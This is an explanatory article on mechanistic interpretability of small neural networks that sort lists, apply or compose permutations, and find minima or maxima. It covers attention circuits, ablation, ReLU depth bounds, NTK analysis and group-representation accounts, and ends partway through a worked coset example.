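# How small neural networks learn to sort, permute and find extreme values in lists

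## The tasks, the networks and the methods of analysis

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. These start at random values, and training changes them gradually until the formula gives the right answers on many examples. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained weights carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

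Large language models have billions of weights, far too many to examine one at a time. Some researchers therefore study very small networks that solve beginner programming exercises, such as sorting a list, rearranging it, or finding its largest or smallest number.

### The tasks

The list 7, 3, 9, 4 is enough to show all of them.

| Task | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Sort the list | 3, 4, 7, 9 |
| Apply the permutation (2, 4, 1, 3) | 3, 4, 7, 9 |
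| Compose (2, 4, 1, 3) with (2, 1, 4, 3) | (4, 2, 3, 1), which turns the list into 4, 3, 9, 7 |
| Find the minimum | 3 |
| Find the maximum | 9 |
| Find the position of the second-largest number | first place, where the 7 stands |

A permutation is a fixed rule for reordering. The rule (2, 4, 1, 3) gives the second entry of a list, then the fourth, the first and the third. It sorts the list 3, 1, 4, 2, but it turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 4, 1, 3, because a permutation, unlike sorting, depends only on the positions of the numbers and not on their size. In the composition task, the network gets two permutations instead of a list and has to give the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. The order matters, since applying (2, 1, 4, 3) and then (2, 4, 1, 3) gives (1, 3, 2, 4), while the reverse order gives (4, 2, 3, 1).

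Small choices in the set-up change what a network has to be able to do. For sorting, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) uses only lists without repeated numbers, because a single attention layer without positional information cannot track how many copies of a number it still has to write. For finding the minimum, the paper allows repeats because they don't change the answer.

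Researchers pick such tasks because a few lines of code give the right answer for any list, and because they can generate as many examples as they need. In a typical run, Gatmiry and colleagues train on 60,000 batches of 4,096 new random lists, about 246 million lists in all. There are about $10^{25}$ ways to choose 16 different numbers between 1 and 256, ignoring order, so a network that correctly sorts new lists of this kind has not memorised them.

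The networks are also small enough for a person to look at every weight. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC found with a 432-weight network that looking at every weight is far from enough to understand them. The tasks also serve as exercises for newcomers. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provide a trained network to analyze each month, and one puzzle is to work out how a transformer finds the maximum of a list.

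### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

A feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), takes in the whole list at once as a column of numbers $x$. Its hidden layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1).$$

Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer then takes weighted sums of the hidden neurons' outputs $h$ and adds its own biases, giving $W_2 h + b_2$. A deeper network has more hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Without ReLU, each output of the network would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and no such sum gives the minimum of every list.

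ReLU makes comparison possible through two identities:

$$\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

For $a = 7$ and $b = 3$, the ReLU term is 4, so the maximum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the minimum is 7 − 4 = 3. For $a = 3$ and $b = 7$, the difference is −4, so the ReLU term is 0 and the formulas return $b = 7$ as the maximum and $a = 3$ as the minimum.

A network that uses the first identity must also pass $b$ itself through the hidden layer, where ReLU would set a negative number to zero. Two extra neurons preserve its value, because $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-b)$. Three hidden neurons are therefore enough to compute the exact maximum of any two numbers. A longer list requires repeated comparisons. For the list 7, 3, 9, 4, comparing 7 with 3 leaves 7, comparing 7 with 9 leaves 9, and comparing 9 with 4 leaves 9.

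A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short column of numbers that it updates at each step. ARC's version has no biases and starts from a state of zeros:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n.$$

The matrix $W^{hi}$ brings in the new number, $W^{hh}$ mixes the old state into the new one, and $W^{oh}$ turns the state into logits after the last number. A logit is the score of one possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit. With $d$ hidden neurons and lists of length $n$, the three matrices have $d + d^2 + nd$ weights in total, which is 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

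The smallest network has one neuron. With an input weight of +1 and a recurrent weight of −1, each new state is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - h_t)$. For the inputs 7, 3, 9, 4, the states are 7, 0, 9, 0. After the second step, the state holds no trace of the 7. A network needs more neurons to compare the 9 with everything before it, and it must use the same weights at every step.

### Transformers and the two circuits of an attention head

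A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. In the sorting task, each whole number up to some limit $N$ is a token, and so is a separator that marks the end of the input. Before training, the transformer's weights don't encode any relation between the tokens for 7 and 8, so it has to learn the order of the numbers during training.

In the running example, the input is 7, 3, 9, 4 and the separator. The transformer then writes the sorted list one token at a time. At the separator it should predict 3, at the 3 it should predict 4, and so on. Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions.

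The computation starts with an embedding. For each token the transformer looks up a vector, a column of the embedding matrix $W_E$. This vector is the start of a running total, the residual stream, to which later parts of the network add their results. An attention head then computes three things from the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, usually divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores of one query into positive weights that add up to 1:

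$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. A full transformer layer then applies an MLP, as described above, at each position. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream vector into one logit per token.

Suppose the transformer has just written the 3, and its scores for 7, 3, 9 and 4 in the input are 3, −2, 1 and 5. The scores for the separator and the 3 it wrote are low enough to ignore. The exponentials of the four scores are about 20.1, 0.1, 2.7 and 148.4, so softmax gives the weights 0.117, 0.001, 0.016 and 0.866. If attending fully to a token adds 10 to that token's own logit and nothing to the others, the logit of 4 rises by 8.66, that of 7 by 1.17 and that of 9 by 0.16, so the transformer correctly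 predicts 4.

Two tables lie behind this example. One gives the score for each pair of tokens, the other the effect of an attended token on each logit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to get both from the weights alone. Write a token as a column $t$ with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so that its embedding is $W_E t$. Then the score, up to the constant, is

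$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q W_E t_i)^\top (W_K W_E t_j) = t_i^\top \left(W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\right) t_j.$$

The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. It has one row and one column per token, and the entry in row 3 and column 4 is the score with which a 3 attends to a 4. Following the value through to the end in the same way gives the logits of a one-layer transformer without an MLP:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_j A_{ij} \left(W_U W_O W_V W_E\right) t_j.$$

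The matrix in brackets is the OV circuit. Its column for token 4 lists what full attention to a 4 adds to each logit. The first term is the direct path, the current token's effect on the prediction without attention.

Trained networks show readable patterns in these tables. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes a QK circuit in a one-layer sorting transformer in which each number attends mostly to numbers slightly larger than itself. For a network that picks the largest number, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports QK scores that are higher for larger tokens and an OV circuit with large positive entries on the diagonal, so that an attended token raises its own logit.

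Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately, even though softmax sits between them. They imagine running the transformer once to record all attention weights, which depend only on the QK circuit, and then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This holds for one layer of attention without an MLP, ignoring layer normalisation (a rescaling step inside most transformers). Position embeddings add further terms of the same form. A second layer is harder to analyse because its queries and keys come from a residual stream that already contains the first layer's results. The score between two tokens then depends on what the first layer attended to, so a single table of token pairs cannot represent it.

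### How to tell which procedure a network uses

Two networks can both sort perfectly and still use different procedures. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from many seeds (different random starting weights), giving each the same training lists in the same order. The networks they compared all sorted lists of the training length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still made no mistakes, while the rest sorted almost no lists correctly. Only the networks that needed the second layer still worked on lists longer than those in training. Testing the intact networks on random lists of the original length would not have separated the two groups, however many lists were used. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say that, in neural networks generally, identical behaviour can come from very different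 computations.

The most direct way to analyze a network is to read its weights. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it doesn't change the function the network computes. ARC therefore rescales each neuron so that its input weight is +1 or −1 before examining the signs and sizes of the weights. In the smallest networks, this kind of analysis can explain the output for every possible input, and researchers have turned such analyses into formal proofs of accuracy.

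The QK and OV tables can also be misread. Scores in different rows of the QK circuit are not comparable, because adding a constant to a whole row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A zero entry may only mean that a second head does the same job. Elhage and colleagues use positive eigenvalues of the OV circuit as a sign that a head copies the tokens it attends to, but they warn that this is not proof. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit.

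Ablation, the removal test from the two-layer experiment, tests whether a part of the network matters. The researcher sets the part's output to zero, or replaces it with its average or with its value on some other input, and measures how much performance drops. A large drop means that the rest of the network cannot do without the part. It does not show what the part computes, and some of the drop may come from the replacement itself if it creates a state that never occurs in normal running. A small drop is also ambiguous, because another part may carry the same information. The researcher can also replace everything except the supposed mechanism and check whether the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues note that a mechanism is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once in practice.

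Attention weights allow a more precise intervention. In the example above, the head put most of its weight on the 4 after the 3. A researcher can overwrite the weights so that all the weight falls on the 9. If the prediction switches to 9, the token this head attends to determines the output. Gatmiry and colleagues count how often such a switch succeeds. In a two-layer network, they can also force the first layer's attention only along the path that bypasses the second layer, which separates its direct influence from its influence through the second layer. The experiment doesn't show how the head selects a token without intervention, and forcing a choice that would never arise in training may produce a response that has little to do with how the network normally works.

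Adversarial inputs test the network's behaviour on lists where a theory of its procedure predicts errors. For sorting, the useful quantity is the gap, the difference between two neighbours in the sorted list. If a head separates close numbers badly, a list such as 5, 3, 6, 4, where every gap is 1, should defeat it. Gatmiry and colleagues found that shuffled runs of consecutive numbers do defeat the networks that sort without their second attention layer, although the measured accuracy of those networks is perfect. Random testing had no real chance of finding this, because only about one in $4 \times 10^{22}$ lists of 16 different numbers between 1 and 256 is such a run. One such failure refutes the claim that a network sorts correctly in general, but finding no failures doesn't prove it, because the search may have missed the lists that cause them.

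The last method is to write a network by hand. If an explanation is right, a person should be able to set the weights according to it and get a network that works. ARC did this for the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and reached 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network it was trying to explain. This shows that ReLU neurons can carry out the procedure. It is much weaker evidence that the trained network uses it, because the trained network has 16 hidden neurons rather than 22, and ARC could not match most of them to handcrafted ones. For this reason, ARC counts an explanation as complete only when it yields a good mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the trained network's accuracy deduced from its weights without running it on samples.

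## Feed-forward networks that find a minimum or apply one fixed permutation

### Finding the minimum by a tournament

A feed-forward network can find the minimum of a list the way a knockout tournament finds a winner. It compares the numbers in pairs, keeps the smaller of each pair, and repeats this until only one number is left.

Each comparison uses the identity $\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. If all the numbers are positive, a comparison takes two hidden neurons. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, which equals $a$, and the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. The network processes the list 7, 3, 9, 5 as follows.

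| Hidden layer | What the neurons compute | Their outputs | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ReLU(7), ReLU(7 − 3), ReLU(9), ReLU(9 − 5) | 7, 4, 9, 4 | 7 − 4 = 3 and 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Second | ReLU(3), ReLU(3 − 5) | 3, 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

No neuron in the first layer outputs the 3 or the 5. The weights into the second layer do the subtractions. If the first layer's outputs are $u_1, u_2, u_3, u_4$, the second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2 - u_3 + u_4)$. Anyone reading such a network's weights would have to combine two layers to see a single comparison.

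This network has two hidden layers and six neurons. If the list can contain negative numbers, each comparison needs a third neuron to preserve $a$, for a total of nine. A list of $n$ numbers needs $n-1$ comparisons and $\log_2 n$ hidden layers, rounded up. With three neurons per comparison, a list of 16 numbers needs 45 neurons in four layers. Comparing the numbers one after another would take 15 layers.

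Flipping the signs of all the inputs and of the output turns a network for the minimum into one for the maximum. Mathematicians usually study the maximum, but their results on depth also apply to the minimum.

### How many layers an exact answer needs

Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that one hidden layer is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers but not of three. The maximum has a kink at the list 7, 7, 3, because raising the first 7 raises the maximum while lowering that 7 leaves the maximum unchanged. It has no kink at 7, 7, 9, because small changes to either 7 leave the maximum at 9. A first-layer neuron has a kink wherever one particular weighted sum of the inputs is zero, so a neuron with a kink wherever the first two numbers are equal has the same kink at both lists. Adding up such neurons can't remove the kink at one list and keep it at the other, but a second hidden layer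 can.

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that nothing shallower than the tournament computes the exact maximum. On that view five numbers would need three hidden layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with a formula that needs only two:

$$\max(a,b,c,d,e) = \tfrac12\left(P_a+P_b+P_c+P_d+Q-R_{ac}-R_{ad}-R_{bc}-R_{bd}\right).$$

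The formula treats $a, b$ and $c, d$ as two pairs. Its terms are

$$P_a = \max\{\max(a+b,\; 2e),\; \max(a,c)+\max(a,d)\},$$
$$Q = \max\{\max(a+b,\; c+d),\; 2e\},$$
$$R_{ac} = \max\{\max(a+b,\; c+d),\; \max(a+c,\; 2e)\}.$$

The other $P$ terms follow the same pattern, each with the sum of its own pair and two comparisons with the other pair. Each of the other $R$ terms replaces $a+c$ with the sum of the two numbers in its subscript. The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima, and the second takes the maximum of two sums of those maxima.

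For the list 7, 3, 9, 5, 4, the four $P$ terms are 16, 14, 18 and 14, and $Q$ is 14. The four $R$ terms are 16, 14, 14 and 14. The formula gives ½(76 − 58) = 9, because all the terms cancel except the 18, which is twice the largest number. When the fifth number is the largest, all nine terms equal twice that number, and there is one more positive term than negative.

The factor ½ matters because Haase, Hertrich and Loho had already proved that the tournament is as shallow as possible for networks with integer weights.

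In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, Rueß and colleagues (2026) then used a computer to find two-layer formulas for the maximum of up to twelve numbers. They looked for combinations of terms of the form "the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima". The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the list, so they summed each term over all orderings of the inputs and only had to check sorted lists. On a sorted list, each pairwise maximum is the later of its two numbers. This turned the search into a system of linear equations, which they solved in exact fractions. In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers. For eight, they solved a system with 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns.

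Reusing the short formulas inside deeper networks gives the following limits on the length of the list.

| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

These are only the best constructions so far. Nobody has proved that a ReLU network needs more than two hidden layers to find the minimum of a list, however long, or to compute any other function it can represent exactly. Rueß and colleagues conjecture that two hidden layers are always enough.

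A network with fewer layers may have to be very wide. Bakaev and colleagues need a number of neurons only proportional to the length of the list, but the search by Rueß and colleagues doesn't limit width. Twelve inputs have about 479 million orderings, and the formula sums over all of them before merging duplicate terms. A tournament for twelve numbers needs four hidden layers and 35 neurons. The tournament is therefore still the more plausible guess at what a small trained network does, even though it isn't the shallowest option.

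### Approximate answers

A trained network rarely computes anything exactly, so it also matters how large a network must be to approximate the maximum well. In *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023) measured the average squared error on random lists of $d$ numbers. A network with two hidden layers, and at most $d(d+1)$ neurons in the wider one, can make this error as small as desired. For ten numbers, that is 110 neurons. A smaller error requires larger weights but no more neurons.

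A simple network for positive numbers shows how large weights can replace layers. The first layer computes by how much each number falls short of every other number. The second layer has one neuron per number, which computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(x_i - M\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\Big)$$

for some large $M$, and the output is the sum of these neurons. For 7, 3, 9, 5 and $M = 10$, the neuron for 9 outputs 9, since no number is larger. The neuron for 7 receives 7 − 20 and outputs zero, as do the other two. The network fails on near ties. If the 7 becomes 8.9, its neuron receives 8.9 − 1, and the output is 16.9 instead of 9. Raising $M$ to 1,000 repairs this list and leaves errors only for still smaller gaps, which random lists seldom contain. An exact tie still gives 18, whatever the value of $M$.

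With one hidden layer, by contrast, the number of neurons has to grow as the permitted error shrinks, and with two it has to grow at least in proportion to $d^2$. Safran and colleagues proved both limits assuming that the weights are at most exponentially large in $d$. With four hidden layers, a width proportional to $d^{4/3}$ is enough, and if the number of layers grows in proportion to $\log\log d$, a width proportional to $d$ is enough.

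### What training finds

All these results concern what some choice of weights can compute, but training may never reach those weights. Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non–Local Tasks*, compared constructed and trained feed-forward networks for sorting. They built the constructed ones from sorting networks, which are fixed plans of comparisons that put any list in order. For 7, 3, 9, 5, such a plan first compares neighbours, giving 3, 7, 5, 9. It then compares the first entry with the third and the second with the fourth, which changes nothing, and finally compares the middle two and swaps them to give 3, 5, 7, 9. The trained networks sorted at most five numbers, depended heavily on their starting weights, and needed more weights than the constructed ones.

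No published work appears to have determined from the weights how a trained feed-forward network sorts a list or finds the minimum of more than two numbers. The closest work on the minimum is *mathematical circuits in neural networks*, a 2022 student project that builds the optimal network for the minimum of two numbers from smaller circuits and reports that the theoretical results also hold in practice. For sorting, *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that learned to compare two numbers, while a separate procedure used the comparisons to order the list. Plots of the network's outputs show that the learned comparison is close to the difference between the two numbers, but they don't show how the neurons compute it.

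Researchers have analyzed how networks find a maximum in more detail, but in attention-only transformers, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. That paper explains a trained MLP that performs a different task, adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The MLP does this by approximating an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle.

An analysis of a minimum-finding MLP would face a similar difficulty even for two numbers, because several sets of weights do the job. Besides $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, a network could compute $b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, or the average of the two, which is

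$$\tfrac12\big(a+b-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big).$$

Four numbers can also be paired in three ways for the first round of a tournament. Networks trained from two different seeds could therefore have different weights and still both implement a tournament.

### Learning one fixed permutation

For a fixed permutation, the gap between what a network can represent and what training finds is much smaller, because mathematicians can calculate the result of training. Giapitzakis, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2025) did this for networks with one hidden layer and no biases in *Exact Learning of Permutations for Nonzero Binary Inputs with Logarithmic Training Size*. The input is a list of $k$ bits with at least one 1, and the correct output is the same list reordered by the permutation. The researchers divide each list by the square root of its number of ones before giving it to the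 network, so that every input vector has length 1.

They train the network on only the $k$ lists that contain a single 1. For $k = 3$ and the permutation (2, 3, 1), which gives the second entry, then the third, then the first, the training examples are

$$100 \to 001, \qquad 010 \to 100, \qquad 001 \to 010.$$

The network should then also get 110, 101, 011 and 111 right. For $k = 30$, the training set has 30 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible lists.

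These three examples determine the permutation, because each one shows where one input position goes. But many networks fit all three and still fail on 110, since a ReLU network's output for 110 need not be the sum of its outputs for 100 and 010. The proof has to show which function training produces.

This is possible in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where the hidden layer is so wide that each weight hardly moves during training. The output then changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights, and the effect of training follows from linear equations. A training step that corrects the output on one input also changes the output on every other input. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly, and so acts as a similarity between inputs. For inputs at an angle $\theta$ to each other it is, up to a constant factor,

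$$\kappa(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

Every input has similarity 1 with itself. Two different training inputs are at right angles and have similarity $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.159.

Take the unseen input 110. Its angle to 100 and to 010 is 45 degrees, which gives a similarity of 0.643, while its similarity to 001 is 0.159. After training, the average output over many random starting points is a weighted sum of the three training outputs. The weights have to account for the overlaps between the training inputs themselves:

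$$\begin{aligned} w_1 + 0.159\,w_2 + 0.159\,w_3 &= 0.643,\\ 0.159\,w_1 + w_2 + 0.159\,w_3 &= 0.643,\\ 0.159\,w_1 + 0.159\,w_2 + w_3 &= 0.159. \end{aligned}$$

The solution is $w_1 = w_2 = 0.557$ and $w_3 = -0.018$. The third weight is negative because the first two already contribute 0.159 × 1.114 = 0.177 to the last equation, slightly more than the required 0.159. The average output is therefore

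$$0.557\,(0,0,1) + 0.557\,(1,0,0) - 0.018\,(0,1,0) = (0.557,\,-0.018,\,0.557).$$

Replacing positive entries with 1 and the rest with 0 gives 101, the permuted form of 110. The two positive entries are well below the rescaled target of 0.707, so the method depends only on the signs. For 111, all three averages are 0.403, which gives 111. The inputs 101 and 011 work like 110. Giapitzakis and colleagues prove that the signs are correct for every $k$, every permutation and every nonzero input.

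### Why one network is not enough

These figures are averages over random starting weights, and individual networks deviate from them. For 110, the variance formula gives each output a standard deviation of about 0.149. This is small enough that the entries at 0.557 rarely change sign, but it is eight times the distance between −0.018 and zero, so about 45% of networks get the sign of the middle entry wrong.

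Giapitzakis and colleagues solve this by training many networks from independent starting points, averaging their outputs and then applying the threshold. The average over $N$ networks has standard deviation $0.149/\sqrt{N}$. With the normal distribution that holds at infinite width, about 110 networks are enough to get 110 right with 90% probability. The paper's general bound is much higher, about 2,200 networks, because the proof requires the average to land within half of its distance from zero and uses an inequality that covers the worst case.

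Longer inputs need larger ensembles. For inputs with a fixed number of ones, such as two, the averages at the zero positions shrink in proportion to $1/k$, while the variance shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$. The number of networks depends on the variance divided by the square of the average, so it grows at most in proportion to $k$. All $k$ output positions must be right at once, which adds a factor of $\log k$ and makes the bound for one input proportional to $k \log k$. The bound rises to a multiple of $k^2$ when all $2^k - 1$ inputs must be right together, because the number of possible errors to rule out grows exponentially with $k$.

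The researchers also tested real networks with 50,000 hidden neurons on inputs of up to 30 bits. They used 1,000 random test inputs with two ones each, which belong to the hardest kind for large $k$. The ensembles needed for 90% accuracy were smaller than the bound, and accuracy reached 100% at every length they tried when the ensemble had enough networks.

The training set works because each symbol appears in every position. Giapitzakis and colleagues say that the result extends to other alphabets if each symbol has its own set of input bits and appears individually in training. Because every symbol appears in training, the result doesn't contradict Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that feed-forward networks fail to copy symbols absent from their training data.

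A permutation of bits is also an unusually easy target. A single layer of weights without ReLU, fitted to the same $k$ examples, has only one solution, the permutation itself, and needs no ensemble. The theorem is interesting because it covers ordinary non-linear networks, whose good behaviour on unseen inputs is usually shown by experiment. But it is about training very wide networks. With 30 bits, each tested network has three million weights, and in the NTK regime training spreads the permutation over tiny changes to all of them. Giapitzakis and colleagues did not recover a circuit from a compact network, and their calculation does not identify any group of neurons that moves a particular bit to its new place.

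## Feed-forward networks that compose two permutations

A network that learns one fixed permutation only has to move each entry of a list to its new place. In the composition task, the network receives two permutations and has to output their composite, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Two research groups analyzed the same kind of trained network and reached different conclusions about how it works. A third group later found that each had described part of the same mechanism.

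### Composition, groups and matrices

Applying the permutation $a = (2,3,1)$ to the list A, B, C gives B, C, A. Applying $b = (2,1,3)$ to that swaps the first two letters and gives C, B, A, so the right answer is $(3,2,1)$. The composite also follows directly from the entries of $a$ and $b$. The first entry of $b$ is 2, and the second entry of $a$ is 3, so the composite starts with 3.

The network receives each permutation as a bare symbol, without access to these digits, so before training nothing in the weights relates (2, 3, 1) to (3, 2, 1). With five items there are 120 symbols, 14,400 possible input pairs and 120 logits. The network has a separate embedding table for each of its two inputs, followed by one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends only on $a$ to a number that depends only on $b$, and applies ReLU to the sum. The logit of each possible answer $c$ is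 a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a bias.

The six permutations of three items form a group. Composing any two gives one of the six, one leaves the order unchanged, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Mathematicians write $S_3$ for this group and $S_5$ for the group of 120 permutations of five items.

A subgroup is a smaller set with the same properties, such as (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), which both leave the third item in place. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. Applying (2, 3, 1) and then each member of this subgroup gives the coset containing (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1), the two permutations that put item 1 last. Cosets formed this way divide the six permutations by their last item. Applying the subgroup's members first instead gives cosets that divide the permutations by the position of item 3.

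A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that composing permutations corresponds to multiplying matrices. In the simplest one, column $j$ has a 1 in the row of the item at position $j$, and zeros elsewhere. For the example,

$$P(a)=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad P(b)=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $P(a)$ on the right by $P(b)$ swaps the first two columns of $P(a)$. The 1s in columns 1, 2 and 3 are then in rows 3, 2 and 1, so the product $P(a)P(b)$ is the matrix of (3, 2, 1).

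All these matrices leave a column of equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction gives the standard representation, which has 2 × 2 matrices for three items and 4 × 4 matrices for five. It is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. One of them, the sign representation, assigns each permutation a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. Here $a$ has sign +1 and $b$ has sign −1, so the composite has sign −1.

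### The first account: multiply matrices and take a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with such matrices. The embeddings turn the two symbols into $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, where $\rho$ is a representation, and the hidden layer computes their product $\rho(ab)$. The output layer then scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

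The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a permutation matrix, it equals the number of items that stay in place, as *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) also notes. The score of $c$ is therefore the number of positions at which $c$ agrees with the true composite. In the example, (3, 2, 1) scores 3. The candidates (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) each agree with it in one position and score 1, and the other two score 0. The standard representation lowers every score by one, so the same candidate still scores highest. The sign representation only separates even candidates from odd ones, so it can't identify the answer on its own.

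Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with 128 hidden neurons trained on $S_5$. They compared its logits with the scores that each representation predicts. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation and zero for the others. Together, the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Replacing the logits with the approximation from these two representations lowered the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70%.

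The weights were consistent with this account. Each embedding table used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, of which 16 correspond to the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices and one to the sign. Of the hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and seven to the sign, while two never produced any output. A linear transformation of the neurons' outputs recovered the product matrices with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$.

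Ablations showed that the network relied on this product. Removing the directions that carry the standard representation of $ab$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 of random guessing. Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ alone made no difference. But the product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, compared with 39.6% for $\rho(a)$ and 37.1% for $\rho(b)$.

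The evidence left a gap at the multiplication itself. For signs, two neurons are enough, because if $s$ and $t$ are each +1 or −1,

$$st = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s).$$

Chughtai and colleagues showed that the hidden layer contained the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, but not how individual neurons produced it.

The solutions also varied across 50 seeds on $S_5$. Most networks used two representations, usually sign and standard, but some used more. Some learned five-dimensional representations, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than a second four-dimensional one, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. This was surprising because the second representation gives better performance for the same total size of weights. Networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but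 they learned the others in no strict order of dimension.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in feed-forward networks and transformers trained on seven groups. They concluded that the networks shared a family of solutions, but that the representations each network learned depended partly on chance.

### The rival account: detect where each item cannot be

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the 720 permutations of six items. They used 40% of all pairs for training, about 5,760 for $S_5$. The networks first memorised these pairs and only much later answered the unseen pairs correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The researchers found that, for almost every neuron, the input it receives from a permutation depends only on which coset of some subgroup the permutation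 belongs to.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether item 5 ends up in first place. This depends on where $a$ puts item 5 and on the position from which $b$ takes its first item. If the two positions are the same, item 5 ends up first. The neuron receives these numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If $a$ puts item 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If $b$ takes its first item from here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

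Permutations that put item 5 in the same position form a coset of the subgroup that leaves item 5 in place. Permutations with the same first entry form a coset of the subgroup that leaves item 1 in place. The neuron thus receives one of five numbers from each input permutation, although each input can be any of 120 permutations.

Let $a = (3,5,1,4,2)$, which puts item 5 in position 2 and so contributes −2. Three choices of $b$ then give:

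| $b$ | Number from $b$ | Sum | Neuron's output | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (5, 3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (1, 3, 2, 5, 4) | 4 | 2 | 2 | (3, 1, 5, 2, 4) |
| (4, 1, 2, 3, 5) | −2 | −4 | 0 | (4, 3, 5, 1, 2) |

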